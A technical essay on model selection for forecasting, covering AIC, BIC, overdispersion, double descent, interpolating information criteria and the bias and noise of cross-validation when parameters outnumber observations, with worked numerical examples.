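| 3 | 4,723 | 995 | 3.7 | 0 |
| 7 | 3,797 | 769 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| 15 | 1,972 | 325 | 0 | 13.7 |
| 31 | 1,754 | 294 | 29.5 | 44.8 |
| 63 | 729 | 86 | 82.6 | 104.7 |
| 127 | 0 | 0 | 202.0 | 229.5 |

Adjusting for ordinary overdispersion would not have changed AIC's choice, because the largest model has the lowest adjusted AIC for any overdispersion factor below about 6.7. The 63-parameter model has the lowest from there to 14, and the 15-parameter model from 14 to 115. The 31-parameter model, which Werpachowska and Werpachowski preferred after cross-validation, does not have the lowest at any factor.

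Factors of 100 and 269 are far too high to be ordinary overdispersion. *Understanding the impact of correlation within pair‐bonds on Cormack–Jolly–Seber models*, a study of tagged animals that live in pairs, repeats the usual interpretation that a factor far above 5 indicates an inadequate model structure. That interpretation fits here, because a simple Markov model moves steadily towards its long-run level, so any real rise or fall in drug use along the way counts as scatter. Dividing by 100 treats those real changes as noise. That may be sensible for a long-range forecast, but it is a judgement about which movements will recur, and the 39 shares cannot confirm it.

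### When the observations are correlated

Utkarsh and Abrams (2025), in *Information Criteria Fail for Dynamical Systems*, studied the effect of measuring the same process more or less often. Their simplest process starts at x₀ and decays towards zero at rate λ, and each measurement adds noise with standard deviation σ. They use AIC to compare the true decay model, which has four parameters, with a pure-noise model, which has two. AIC favours the decay model only if it reduces the squared error by more than 4σ².

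With n measurements at f per unit of time, they find that AIC selects the decay model only when f lies between two limits:

$$f_{\text{low}} = \frac{8\lambda\sigma^2}{x_0^2}, \qquad f_{\text{high}} = \frac{n^{3/2}\lambda x_0}{4\sqrt{3}\,\sigma}.$$

Below the lower limit, too few measurements fall in the early period before the signal has died away. Above the upper limit, the n measurements cover so short a time that the signal barely changes. The paper's example uses x₀ = 1, λ = 0.1, σ = 2.5 and n = 2,000, which puts the limits at 5 and 516. (The figure caption gives the upper limit as about 2,000, which does not follow from the formula.) At f = 516 the record lasts 3.9 units of time, in which the signal falls only from 1 to 0.68, while the noise has σ = 2.5.

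In these failures AIC selects a model that is too simple, the opposite of the marijuana case. BIC, with its larger penalty, has the same two limits but a narrower range between them. The result is useful for planning an experiment, but it is weaker evidence of a flaw in AIC than the paper's title suggests. Utkarsh and Abrams blame the assumption of independent observations. In their simulations, though, the noise is independent, so the likelihood of the decay model is correct. AIC selects the pure-noise model because the data contain almost no sign of the decay. When they fixed the length of the record and measured an oscillation more often, the extra data always helped.

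Correlated noise is a more serious problem, and it favours flexible models. Suppose each error has a correlation of 0.6 with the next, and a forecaster who assumes independent errors tests a useless predictor that changes slowly, such as a trend. In a long series, the apparent gain in fit is about (1 + 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 4 times what it would be with independent errors, the same effect as a dispersion factor of 4. AIC then accepts the useless trend about 48% of the time instead of 16%. At n = 100, BIC accepts it about 28% of the time instead of 3%. Correlated errors are common in forecasting data because whatever a model omits this month is usually still missing next month. The remedy is to model the correlation before comparing any criteria, for example by letting the errors follow an autoregression.

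### When there are many candidates

In Hansen's one-parameter example, the same Z₁² appears with opposite signs in the equations for old and fresh data, so the link between the two holds for each fit, not only on average. If a fit beats the true parameters by 6 on the old data, its expected loss on fresh data is also 6. AIC subtracts the same amount from every model of a given size, however much of its fit is due to chance. A forecaster who picks the best score from a long list therefore tends to pick the model that benefited most from chance, which has the largest expected loss on fresh data. Hansen calls this the winner's curse.

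He illustrates this with regressions on 100 observations, each using one useless predictor. On his scale higher is better, and the true model, with no predictor, averages −100 on fresh data. Among 20 such regressions, the one with the best AIC has an apparent score of −97.2 after subtracting the penalty, but it averages −104.9 on fresh data. A regression picked at random from the 20 averages −101.0, and the one with the worst AIC averages −100.0, the best of the 20.

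All 20 models are truly equally good, which is the least favourable case for any selection rule, so Hansen's data on the American economy are a fairer test. He predicted each of 131 monthly series a year ahead, first with a small benchmark model and then with one extra predictor, the best-fitting of 260. He fitted both models to data from 1960 to 1994. The extra predictor improved the fit on those years for all nine headline series, such as inflation, unemployment and industrial production, but made forecasts on later data worse for seven of them. For unemployment, it reduced the average squared error from 1.02 to 0.55 on the old data but raised it from 0.26 to 0.56 on the new data.

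With some 400 monthly observations, the improvement for unemployment lowers AIC by roughly 250 points, far more than the penalty per added parameter, which is 2 for AIC and 6 for BIC. If errors are independent, luck among 260 candidates cannot produce a gain that large. But year-ahead forecasts made every month overlap heavily, so their errors are strongly correlated, and the relationship may also have changed after 1994. Hansen's example probably combines several problems, as real forecasting usually does.

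In another test he fitted models of five US interest rates to the odd months between 1960 and 2008 and scored them on the even months, then swapped the two. The models used between 1 and 12 past months of data. AIC selected 10 months both times, but 2 months did best on the other half of the data, by more than 150 points of log-likelihood. BIC, which has a heavier penalty, selected 2 and 1, and its selections were clearly better in this test.

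BIC's protection weakens as the list grows, though. With 100 observations and 1,000 useless predictors, about 32 of them would individually pass BIC's test, and about 157 would pass AIC's. A forecaster who added them in turn would soon reach the region where RSS collapses. Zhang and colleagues describe an extended BIC for such cases. With d available predictors, it adds

$$2\gamma \ln\binom{d}{p},$$

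where γ is a constant between 0 and 1 that the analyst chooses, p here counts the predictors in the model, and the binomial coefficient is the number of different models of that size. In the example, with γ = 1, the cost of the first predictor rises from 4.6 to 18.4, and the chance that any of the 1,000 useless ones passes drops to about 2%. The price is that the criterion will also miss real but modest effects. Its proof of consistency assumes that only a few predictors matter, which is often untrue of economic data.

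The simplest protection is to compare fewer models. Burnham and Anderson object to studies that fit more than a million models to samples of 60 to 200, and want researchers to choose a small set of plausible candidates first. They make an exception when prediction is the only objective. Hansen's results suggest that this exception is too generous, because the winner's curse harms predictions. He prefers averaging several models, or shrinking their coefficients, to selecting one.

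### Why fewer parameters are not always safer

The smaller model is sometimes the worse choice for forecasting. Findley (1991), in *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC*, constructed two cases in which the larger model predicts new data better, yet the probability that BIC selects the smaller one approaches 1 as the sample grows.

In the first case, the series has a mean of a/(2√t) at time t, which slowly fades towards zero, and noise of variance 1. One model always predicts zero, and the other predicts a constant estimated from the data. Findley shows that the constant does better on a fresh copy of the series whenever a² exceeds 1. With a = 3, AIC selects the constant more than 90% of the time. BIC selects it roughly 70% of the time at n = 100, half the time at n = 10,000 and a quarter of the time at n = 1,000,000, so BIC selects the better model less often as n grows.

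The ranking reverses, however, when the models forecast the next observation rather than a fresh copy of the same period. The sample average is close to a/√n, but the mean of the next observation is only about a/(2√n). The constant therefore overshoots by as much as the zero forecast undershoots, and it also has estimation error, so the model with no parameters forecasts the next value slightly better. Findley's example is a sound objection to BIC as a guide to describing the data, but it does not show that the larger model would forecast better.

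The second case avoids this weakness because the series behaves the same way throughout. It is an autoregression of order 6 in which the last three values, taken singly or together, do not help predict the next one. Both candidate models wrongly rely on only those three values, one using the value from two steps back and the other using the values from one and three steps back. The ideal coefficients are all zero, so the models differ only in how much error they add by estimating them.

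AIC assumes that each coefficient adds 1 unit of squared error in total, as it would if the data were independent. In Findley's example, the smaller model's single coefficient adds 26.3 units, while the larger model's two coefficients add 2.9 and 2.4. The one-parameter model therefore overfits about five times as much as the two-parameter model, and AIC selects the better one only 17% of the time. When Findley generated 1,000 processes of this type at random, 577 contained a pair of models with the same reversal.

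Takeuchi's information criterion (1976) is meant for this situation. It replaces p with an estimate, from the data, of how much error the parameters actually add. Burnham and Anderson warn that it needs quite large samples, because the estimate depends on two p × p matrices. A forecaster with more parameters than observations cannot estimate these matrices reliably, and is left with the parameter count, which can be too high or too low.

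## Measuring complexity when a model fits the data exactly

In ordinary regression, the parameter count is a fair measure of flexibility because each extra coefficient lets the fitted values follow the data more closely. With 20 observations, the model fits exactly at p = 20, and further parameters only add more ways of reaching the same fit.

Suppose a single observation has the value 10, and its two predictors have the values 1 and 2. The coefficient pairs (10, 0), (0, 5) and (2, 4) all fit it exactly. For a new case in which the predictors are 1 and 0, these three models forecast 10, 0 and 2. Because the models fit the data equally well, the forecast depends on the rule used to choose among them.

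The most common rule picks the minimum-norm fit, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Here its coefficients are 2 and 4, whose squares sum to 20, compared with 100 and 25 for the other two fits. Ridge regression, which minimises the squared errors plus a penalty on the squared coefficients, approaches the same fit as the penalty goes to zero. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, show that gradient descent, which adjusts the coefficients in many small steps, also ends at this fit if it starts from zero. Software may therefore return the minimum-norm fit even if no one chose it.

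The minimum-norm rule's forecast depends on the units of the predictors. If the forecaster changes the units of the second predictor so that its value is 4 instead of 2, the minimum-norm coefficients become 0.59 and 2.35, and the forecast for the same new case drops from 2 to 0.59. Ordinary least squares with p below n would give the same forecast in any units. In Bayesian terms, the minimum-norm rule amounts to a prior belief that all the coefficients are about equally small in whatever units the data use.

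### Effective degrees of freedom

A more general measure of flexibility asks how strongly the fitted values respond to the data. If ŷᵢ is the fitted value for observation yᵢ and σ² is the noise variance, the effective degrees of freedom are

$$\text{df} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{Cov}(y_i,\hat{y}_i).$$

For least squares with p below n, the effective degrees of freedom equal the number of coefficients. Efron's optimism formula holds for any fitting method if the effective degrees of freedom replace the number of coefficients.

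In an exact fit, every fitted value equals its observation, so each covariance is σ² and the degrees of freedom, which are the sum of the covariances divided by σ², equal n. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) point out in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* that the degrees of freedom are therefore the same for a smooth exact fit and a wild one. AIC doesn't distinguish them either, because the version for known σ² gives every exact fit the same score, 2nσ², and if σ² has to be estimated, every score is minus infinity.

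The tie is correct for what AIC estimates, the error in predicting new outcomes at the old predictor values. Every exact fit predicts the old outcomes there, so they all have the same error, 2σ². A forecaster needs predictions at new predictor values, where exact fits can differ widely.

Ridge regression shows how the count can be far below p when the fit is not exact. With an unpenalised intercept and a penalty λ,

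$$\text{df} = 1 + \sum_j \frac{d_j}{d_j+\lambda},$$

where the dⱼ are eigenvalues that measure how much the predictors vary in each independent direction. Take five observations and 100 predictors. After the averages are subtracted, five observations can vary in at most four directions, so at most four eigenvalues are above zero. Suppose they are 9, 4, 1 and 0.25.

| Penalty λ | Effective degrees of freedom |
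|---|---|
| 0 (minimum-norm fit) | 5.00 |
| 0.01 | 4.95 |
| 1 | 3.40 |
| 10 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 1.13 |

With λ = 1 the terms are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, plus 1 for the intercept, so the model counts as having 3.4 parameters. The penalty has little effect on the directions in which the predictors vary most and shrinks the others much more. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme comparison. A regression with 1,000 predictors and a huge penalty counts as having 1 parameter, the intercept, while one with 15 unpenalised predictors counts as having 16, if there are at least 16 observations.

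AIC can use this count to compare ridge models that have a substantial penalty. As λ approaches zero, the count rises to n regardless of p, and the models tie again.

### Double descent

The clearest example of how exact fits differ uses predictors that are all useless. Suppose that p uncorrelated predictors, each with variance 1, have no relation to the outcome, which has mean zero and noise variance σ². The forecaster uses least squares when p is below n and the minimum-norm fit when it is above. The excess error is the squared error on new data beyond σ², which no forecast can avoid. Hastie and colleagues give its value when n and p are both large:

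$$\text{excess error} = \begin{cases} \sigma^2\,\dfrac{p}{n-p} & p<n,\\[2ex] \sigma^2\,\dfrac{n}{p-n} & p>n.\end{cases}$$

For small samples with normally distributed predictors, Patil and colleagues give the exact value below the threshold, p/(n−p−1), and the same calculation gives n/(p−n−1) above it. With n = 20 and σ² = 1:

| p | Excess error, large-sample formula | Excess error, exact | Effective degrees of freedom |
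|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 10 |
| 18 | 9.0 | 18.0 | 18 |
| 22 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 40 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 20 |
| 200 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 20 |

The error climbs as p approaches n, then falls again as p grows past n, a pattern known as double descent. The large-sample formula gives about half the true error near p = n, and the exact average error is infinite for p from 19 to 21.

Near the threshold, the model has barely enough coefficients to reproduce 20 noisy values, so the coefficients must be very large, and they offset each other on the old data but not on new data. With more predictors, the model can fit the same values using many small coefficients. On a new case, their contributions have random signs and mostly cancel. With one observation and 100 such predictors, the forecast for a new case is typically about a tenth the size of the observed value.

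The best possible forecast here is zero, so the excess error is the average squared size of the forecast. There is no signal to find, so the error falls from 20 to 0.11 only because the forecast shrinks towards zero. No exact fit in the table does as well as forecasting zero every time. If the model has an intercept, the forecast shrinks towards the historical average instead, which is how Guo and colleagues explain some apparent successes in predicting stock returns. A falling error curve is therefore weak evidence for a large model unless the model's error also drops below that of the historical average.

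Hastie and colleagues show that if the predictors account for a variance of r², spread evenly among them, the minimum-norm fit has an additional error of r²(1 − n/p), because n observations give information about only n of the p directions. A forecast of zero has an excess error of r². If r² is no larger than σ², the minimum-norm fit is worse than a forecast of zero at every p above n. If r² is 4σ², the minimum-norm fit is better once p exceeds 4n/3. Among values of p above n, its excess error is lowest at p = 2n, where it is 3σ², compared with 4σ² for the forecast of zero. Even then, the lowest error overall is at some p below n.

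A model that fits the data exactly can predict best when the predictors are many noisy measurements of a few underlying factors. Economic indicators, for example, might be noisy measurements of the business cycle. Each new predictor then adds information about the same factors, and Hastie and colleagues find that the prediction error can keep falling as predictors are added, with the best ridge penalty close to zero. Their results assume independent observations, so they are only a rough guide for time series.

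Patil and colleagues propose a second count of degrees of freedom that can distinguish between models that fit the data exactly. It is the number of coefficients at which an ordinary regression would have the same gap as the model between error on the fitted data and error at new predictor values. In the table's example, their formula gives 18.1 for p = 22, 11.4 for p = 40 and 7.9 for p = 200. By this measure, the model with 200 parameters is less flexible than the one with 10. Calculating the count requires the model's error on new data, which they suggest estimating by cross-validation. The count therefore can't replace testing a large model on new data, though it helps explain why the model did well.

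### The Interpolating Information Criterion

BIC's derivation fails for an overparameterised model because the likelihood has a surface of equally good fits instead of a single peak. *The Interpolating Information Criterion for Overparameterized Models* (Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by averaging the likelihood over the n fitted values instead of the p parameters. Every setting of the parameters implies a set of fitted values, so a prior on the parameters implies a prior on the fitted values, and the average is the same under either. The paper calls this Bayesian duality.

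In linear regression the steps are short. Let X be the table of predictor values, with one row per observation, and let each coefficient have a normal prior with mean zero and variance τ. The fitted values then have a joint normal distribution with covariance matrix τXXᵀ, which has only n rows and columns however large p is. If the assumed noise goes to zero, the fitted values must equal the data, and the probability of the data is the height of that normal distribution at the observed values. Choosing the τ that makes the data most probable and dropping constants gives

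$$\text{IIC} = \ln\lVert b\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{n}\ln\det(XX^{\mathsf T}) - \ln n,$$

where ‖b‖² is the sum of squared coefficients in the minimum-norm fit, and the lowest value wins. The first term favours models that can fit the data with small coefficients. The second penalises models that could easily have produced many other data sets, since they spread their probability more thinly. Multiplying every predictor by 10 lowers the first term and raises the second by the same amount, so a common change of units has no effect.

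The criterion gives sensible results in the example with 20 observations and useless, normally distributed predictors. Multiplied by n, it is on the same scale as BIC. On average it is worse than the BIC of the model with no predictors, which forecasts zero, by 31 points at p = 22, 7.4 points at p = 40 and 1.0 point at p = 200. It therefore ranks the three exact fits in the order of their true errors.

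For nonlinear models, the criterion also needs the penalty or prior that the fitting rule implies, the rate at which each fitted value changes with each parameter, and a term for the curvature of the set of exact fits. For a neural network the implied prior is usually unknown, which limits the criterion's practical use. Hodgkinson and colleagues tested the linear version on samples of 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Their predictors were random Fourier features, which are sines and cosines of random combinations of the original inputs. Away from the threshold, the criterion fell as the test error fell.

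*A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators* (Hu and Hodgkinson, 2026) extends the formula to exact fits that minimise other measures of coefficient size, including the sum of absolute values. Minimising that sum sets many coefficients to zero. The paper tests the criterion on seven image collections and one set of body-temperature measurements, varying p within each. For the minimum-norm fit, the rank correlation between the criterion and the test error was 0.98 to 1.00 on the image collections and 0.80 on the temperatures.

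Those correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the test error mostly fell as p rose, and p alone would probably have ranked the models about as well. A more demanding test replaced the Fourier features with polynomials of the temperature data, which predicted poorly. The criterion then moved with the test error instead of falling steadily. This result is encouraging but comes from one data set. The extension also does not always cover large p. If the fit minimises the sum of cubed coefficient sizes, for example, the criterion exists only for p up to 3n.

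Neither paper tests the criterion on a time series. A forecaster could compute the linear formula with past values as predictors, but it is uncertain how the result would relate to error on new data. *A PAC-Bayesian Perspective on the Interpolating Information Criterion* (Hodgkinson, Salomone and colleagues, 2023) proves that the criterion appears in an upper bound on that error, but the proof assumes independent observations and the paper reports no experiments. The zero-noise assumption is also a concern, because the criterion compares exact fits and most economic or survey series contain noise that a good model should leave unfitted.

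### Gibbs-based criteria

Chen, Bu and Wornell (2023), in *Gibbs-Based Information Criteria and the Over-Parameterized Regime*, use a different approach that does not require an exact fit. They consider a probability distribution over all possible parameters, called the Gibbs distribution, rather than a single best set. This distribution favours parameters that fit the data well and are plausible under the prior. A number called the inverse temperature sets how much weight the fit gets.

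For parameters drawn from this distribution, two formulas hold exactly at any n and p. In the first, the average gap between error on the fitted data and error on new data depends on how much information the data and the drawn parameters share, which gives a version of AIC. In the second, the probability of the data under the model depends on the average fit and on how far the distribution is from the prior, which gives a version of BIC. When p is fixed and n is large, the penalties reduce to the usual AIC and BIC penalties.

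The inputs are a prior, an inverse temperature, a noise variance and a sample of parameters from the Gibbs distribution, obtained by simulation. The AIC version also requires knowing how the parameters would vary across data sets. Chen and colleagues note that a forecaster can estimate that gap from validation data. They develop only the BIC version further for overparameterised models.

A simulation tested the Gibbs-based BIC on 200 observations of a linear process with 400 inputs, using p random features as predictors. The test error peaked at p = 200, then fell below the lowest error of any smaller model. Ordinary BIC selected a model of moderate size. The Gibbs-based BIC correctly selected a large one, but it had no peak at p = 200, so its ranking of the other models did not match their test errors. The mismatch changed with the prior.

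Some mismatch is unavoidable. The probability of the data is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each observation, given the earlier ones, so it includes predictions made from almost no data, where the prior matters most. A forecaster cares only about predictions made with all n observations. The experiment used independent observations, as the theory assumes, and Chen and colleagues report no test on a time series.

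### Many candidate predictors, few in the model

A forecaster with 100 observations and 1,000 possible predictors can choose a model that uses only five. Then p is well below n, the model does not fit the data exactly, and the likelihood has an ordinary peak. The remaining danger is the winner's curse, which extended BIC is designed to reduce.

J. Chen and Z. Chen introduced extended BIC in 2008. With 100 observations, its strongest setting, γ = 1, penalizes a model with five predictors chosen from 1,000 by 82.5 points, compared with 23.0 under BIC. Under BIC, the five predictors must together explain about 21% of the variance in the data for the model to be selected over one with no predictors. Under extended BIC they must explain about 56%, which five predictors rarely do in forecasting problems.

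Extended BIC does not address the other difficulty in forecasting, which is that every candidate may be wrong and its errors correlated. Hsu, Ing and Tong, in *On Model Selection from a Finite Family of Possibly Misspecified Time Series*, designed their misspecification-resistant information criterion for that case. For a regression that forecasts h steps ahead, they show that the mean squared forecast error is approximately

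$$\mathrm{E}(\varepsilon_h^2) + \frac{L_h}{n}.$$

The first term is the error that would remain with the best possible coefficients. The second is the error added by estimating them, and it replaces the parameter count. L_h includes the correlations between forecast errors up to h − 1 steps apart, which arise because multi-step forecasts overlap.

L_h can differ a lot from the value a simple parameter count gives. Suppose each value of a series is 0.8 times the previous one plus independent noise of variance σ². For a one-step forecast with a single coefficient, both are σ². For a two-step forecast, the count gives 1.64σ², the variance of the two-step error, but L_h is 2.92σ².

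The criterion estimates both terms from the data and selects the model with the lowest remaining error. If models tie, it selects the one with the least error from estimating its parameters. Hsu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed list of candidates and a large n, the selected model forecasts about as well as the best on the list, even if none of them is correct, a guarantee that neither AIC nor BIC has.

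When there are more possible predictors than observations, Hsu and colleagues first shorten the list. They add the most useful predictor at each step, use an information criterion to choose where to stop, and then remove predictors that have become redundant. The misspecification-resistant criterion is then used to compare the short models that remain. Hsu and colleagues illustrate the method on simulated and real data, so it has evidence from time series that the criteria for exact fits lack. The method requires a stationary series, whose average and correlations stay the same over time. It cannot score an exact fit, because L_h depends on the inverse of a p × p matrix, and that inverse cannot be computed from n observations when p is larger than n.

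## Leave-one-out and k-fold cross-validation with more parameters than data

Cross-validation does not require counting parameters, so a forecaster can use it on a model of any size. But refitting can be slow, each refit uses fewer observations than the final model will, and the score is noisy. The smaller training sets distort the score most when p is close to n.

### Leave-one-out without refitting

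For least squares and ridge regression, a single fit gives every leave-one-out error. If observation yᵢ rises by 1, its fitted value ŷᵢ rises by a fixed amount hᵢ, called the observation's leverage. The leverages add up to the effective degrees of freedom.

Let ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎ be the prediction for observation i from a model fitted to the other n − 1. If the forecaster replaced yᵢ with ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎ and refitted to all n observations, the model would be the same as without observation i, because the extra point adds no error. Its fitted value would then also be ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎. So a change of yᵢ − ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎ in the observation changes the fitted value by ŷᵢ − ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎, and the ratio of the two changes is hᵢ. Rearranging gives

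$$y_i-\hat{y}_{(-i)}=\frac{y_i-\hat{y}_i}{1-h_i}.$$

In the ten-year example, the line's fitted value for year 7 is 20.87, the true value is 20 and the leverage is 0.127. Dividing the residual, −0.873, by one minus the leverage, 0.873, gives −1.0, which is the error in predicting year 7 from a line refitted without it.

In an exact fit every residual is 0 and every leverage is 1, so the formula becomes 0/0. Hastie and colleagues get round this by starting from ridge regression with a small penalty. The numerator and the denominator then both contain the penalty as a factor, which cancels before it goes to zero. If G = XXᵀ, the n × n table of products between the rows of predictors, the result for a minimum-norm fit is

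$$y_i-\hat{y}_{(-i)}=\frac{[G^{-1}y]_i}{[G^{-1}]_{ii}}.$$

Take two observations and three predictors. The first observation has predictors (1, 0, 1) and the value 4, and the second has predictors (0, 1, 1) and the value 1. Then

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad G^{-1}=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad G^{-1}y=\begin{pmatrix}7/3\\-2/3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Dividing each entry by 2/3 gives leave-one-out errors of 3.5 and −1. Refitting gives the same errors. Without the first observation, the minimum-norm coefficients are (0, 0.5, 0.5), which predict 0.5 when the observed value is 4. Without the second, they are (2, 0, 2), which predict 2 when the observed value is 1. The model fits both observations exactly, but its leave-one-out errors are not much smaller than those of forecasting zero, which are 4 and 1.

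If the model has an unpenalised intercept, the same formula works after subtracting the row and column averages from G and replacing the inverse with a pseudoinverse, since the centred G has no ordinary inverse. Models such as the Markov models of marijuana use have no such shortcut, so leave-one-out required too much computation for the largest of them.

### When leave-one-out finds the right penalty

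Ridge regression with p above n still requires choosing a penalty. In *Uniform Consistency of Cross-Validation Estimators for High-Dimensional Ridge Regression*, Patil, Wei and colleagues (2021) proved that leave-one-out cross-validation chooses it well in large samples, because the leave-one-out error converges to the true prediction error as n and p grow with p/n approaching a constant. They proved the same for generalised cross-validation, which replaces each leverage in the leave-one-out shortcut with the average leverage.

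The convergence is uniform, meaning that the largest gap between the two error curves over a range of penalties goes to zero. In the limit, the penalty that minimises the leave-one-out error therefore gives predictions as good as those from the best penalty in the range. Convergence at each penalty separately would not guarantee this, because a large gap could still appear somewhere in the range and the leave-one-out minimum could fall there.

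The range of penalties can include zero unless p/n approaches 1, so leave-one-out can correctly select a model that fits the data exactly. The range can even include slightly negative penalties, which enlarge the coefficients. In simulations with 6,000 observations and 12,000 predictors, the best penalty was negative when the signal lay along the direction in which the predictors varied most, and the leave-one-out curve followed the true error closely there too.

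The proof makes these assumptions:

- The observations are independent draws from one distribution.
- The outcome is a linear function of the predictors plus independent noise of constant variance.
- The predictors are linear mixtures of independent variables, and their variance in every direction stays between two fixed positive limits.
- The sum of squared coefficients stays bounded as p grows.

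Linearity is the easiest requirement to relax. *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression* (2026) extends the result for generalised cross-validation to misspecified linear models.

Independence matters more for forecasting. If neighbouring errors are correlated, the observations next to the omitted one share part of its noise, and a flexible model can score well by copying them, which it cannot do when predicting the future. Guo and colleagues, who apply the theorem to stock returns, acknowledge that real returns have persistent predictors and changing variance, and that theory for such data is still an open problem.

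The theorem also gives no minimum n. Patil, Wei and colleagues suggest that convergence may be slow when the best penalty is near zero, where an overparameterised model fits the data exactly or almost exactly.

### The cost of leaving out more data

K-fold cross-validation estimates the error of a model trained on n − n/K observations. If p is well below n, that model is only slightly worse than the one trained on all n. Near p = n, removing a few observations can move a model onto or off the peak of the double-descent curve. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) describes experiments in which the peak appears as n varies for a fixed model.

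*Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) gives the exact average error for any n and p when the predictors are independent and normally distributed. The formula also gives the average cross-validation score when n is set to the size of the smaller training sets. The table uses 20 observations, predictors unrelated to the outcome and a noise variance of 1, so a forecast of zero has an error of 1.

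| p | True error (trained on 20) | Leave-one-out (19) | Ten-fold (18) | Five-fold (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.11 | 2.25 | 2.43 | 3.00 |
| 16 | 6.33 | 9.00 | 17.0 | infinite |
| 18 | 19.0 | infinite | infinite | 17.0 |
| 20 | infinite | infinite | 19.0 | 6.33 |
| 40 | 2.05 | 1.95 | 1.86 | 1.70 |
| 200 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.09 |

Five-fold cross-validation reverses the correct order of the models with 16, 18 and 20 parameters. It gives the 16-parameter model an infinite average error, because each refit estimates 16 parameters from 16 observations, and it gives the 20-parameter model an average error of 6.33, which is the true figure for the 16-parameter model. An infinite average means that occasional samples produce enormous errors, though any single score is still finite. Leave-one-out also overstates the error of the 16-parameter model, but it correctly ranks that model first.

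None of the models is worth using here, since the predictors are useless. But suppose the 16 predictors explain a signal with a variance of 20. Least squares with all 20 observations still has an error of 6.33, while forecasting zero has an error of 21. Five-fold cross-validation would probably reject the 16-parameter model even though it is clearly useful.

The bias changes sign above the threshold, because removing data moves the model closer to the peak when p = 10 and further from it when p = 40. The true errors of these two models are nearly equal, but five-fold cross-validation estimates them at 3.00 and 1.70, which wrongly favours the overparameterised model by a large margin. A real signal reduces this advantage, because fewer observations also provide less information about the coefficients. If the 40 predictors explain a signal with a variance of 4, the average error is 4.05 with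 20 observations and 4.10 with 16.

A longer series does not solve the problem for K-fold. With n = 2,000 and p = 1,600, the true error is 5.01 and the average leave-one-out score is 5.02, but the average five-fold score is infinite because each fold still trains on exactly 1,600 observations, the same as the number of parameters. For this reason, Patil, Wei and colleagues warn that the usual choices of 5 and 10 folds can be badly biased when p is large. *Evaluation and Optimization of Leave-one-out Cross-validation for the Lasso* (2025) likewise notes that in ordinary least squares, when p is close to n, even a slightly larger training set can reduce the bias substantially.

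A substantial ridge penalty flattens the peak, so five-fold cross-validation is much safer for tuning a well-penalised model than for comparing unpenalised ones. The forecaster must still scale the penalty to the size of the training set. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, note that a total penalty set from the full sample is heavier per observation when applied to a smaller training set. With five folds it is 1.25 times as heavy, so cross-validation evaluates a different model from the one the forecaster will use.

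### Why some five-fold scores for the surveys are so large

In the marijuana study, the 7-parameter model's five-fold score was 53,538 points behind the best and much worse than those of the larger models. Smaller training sets do not explain this, because five-fold cross-validation trains on about 31 of the 39 surveys, so any double-descent peak would fall near the 31-parameter model.

A more likely cause is that Werpachowska and Werpachowski scored the omitted surveys by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a logarithmic score with no upper limit, whereas squared error has an upper limit when the forecast is a share between 0 and 100%. The table compares the two scores for a survey of 15,000 students, 20% of whom use marijuana.

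| Predicted share | Logarithmic score | Squared error (percentage points squared) |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 84 | 16 |
| 5% | 2,097 | 225 |
| 1% | 6,430 | 361 |
| 0.1% | 13,229 | 396 |
| 0.001% | 27,033 | 400 |
| 0% | infinite | 400 |

When an event happens, having predicted it at 0.001% instead of 1% hardly changes the squared error, but it makes the logarithmic score 2.5 times as large. A few such predictions close to zero can therefore outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones.

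The published totals allow a rough test of this explanation. If the 7-parameter model's 53,538 points came evenly from all the surveys, then on average over the 300 random splits it would have to predict about 7% or 40% whenever the true share was 20%. That is implausible for a model that misses by about 3.5 percentage points on the data it was fitted to and beats the 3-parameter model in time-series cross-validation. But a single fold in which the model predicts 0.1% for all eight omitted surveys adds about 106,000 points, so one such fold in every ten would produce the whole gap.

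Leave-one-out is less exposed because it removes only one survey at a time, and the surveys on either side hold the fitted curve in place. It may also be less exposed because, as Werpachowska and Werpachowski define it, it never omits the first survey, which is where the Markov model starts. Their definition of five-fold allows that survey to be omitted. The fit then has to infer the starting shares from later years, and it may push them close to 0 or 100%. But the 7-parameter model also has the worst leave-one-out score, 6,866 points behind the best, so a missing first survey cannot be the full explanation.

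All of this is an inference, because Werpachowska and Werpachowski report only the average over the 300 splits. The median would show whether a few failures account for the result, and repeating the comparison with squared error would be another check. A forecaster who needs reliable probabilities may want the harsh logarithmic penalty, because treating a common event as nearly impossible is a serious mistake. Squared error is a better match for someone who only wants next year's share to within a point or two. With either score, the errors are worth examining fold by fold before averaging them.

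### How noisy the estimate is

O'Connell and Speiser divide the variance of a cross-validation score into two parts: sampling variance, which comes from the particular data the forecaster observed, and split noise, which comes from the random assignment of observations to folds. Repeating K-fold R times with new random splits and averaging divides the split noise by R and leaves the sampling variance unchanged.

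The simplest forecasting model, the average of the past values, shows how large the two parts are. With 20 independent, normally distributed observations of variance 1, the forecast's true mean squared error is 1.050. The exact results are below.

| Method | Average score | Variance of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Two-fold | 1.100 | 0.170 |
| Five-fold | 1.063 | 0.124 |
| Five-fold, repeated 10 times | 1.063 | 0.119 |
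| Ten-fold | 1.056 | 0.119 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.053 | 0.117 |

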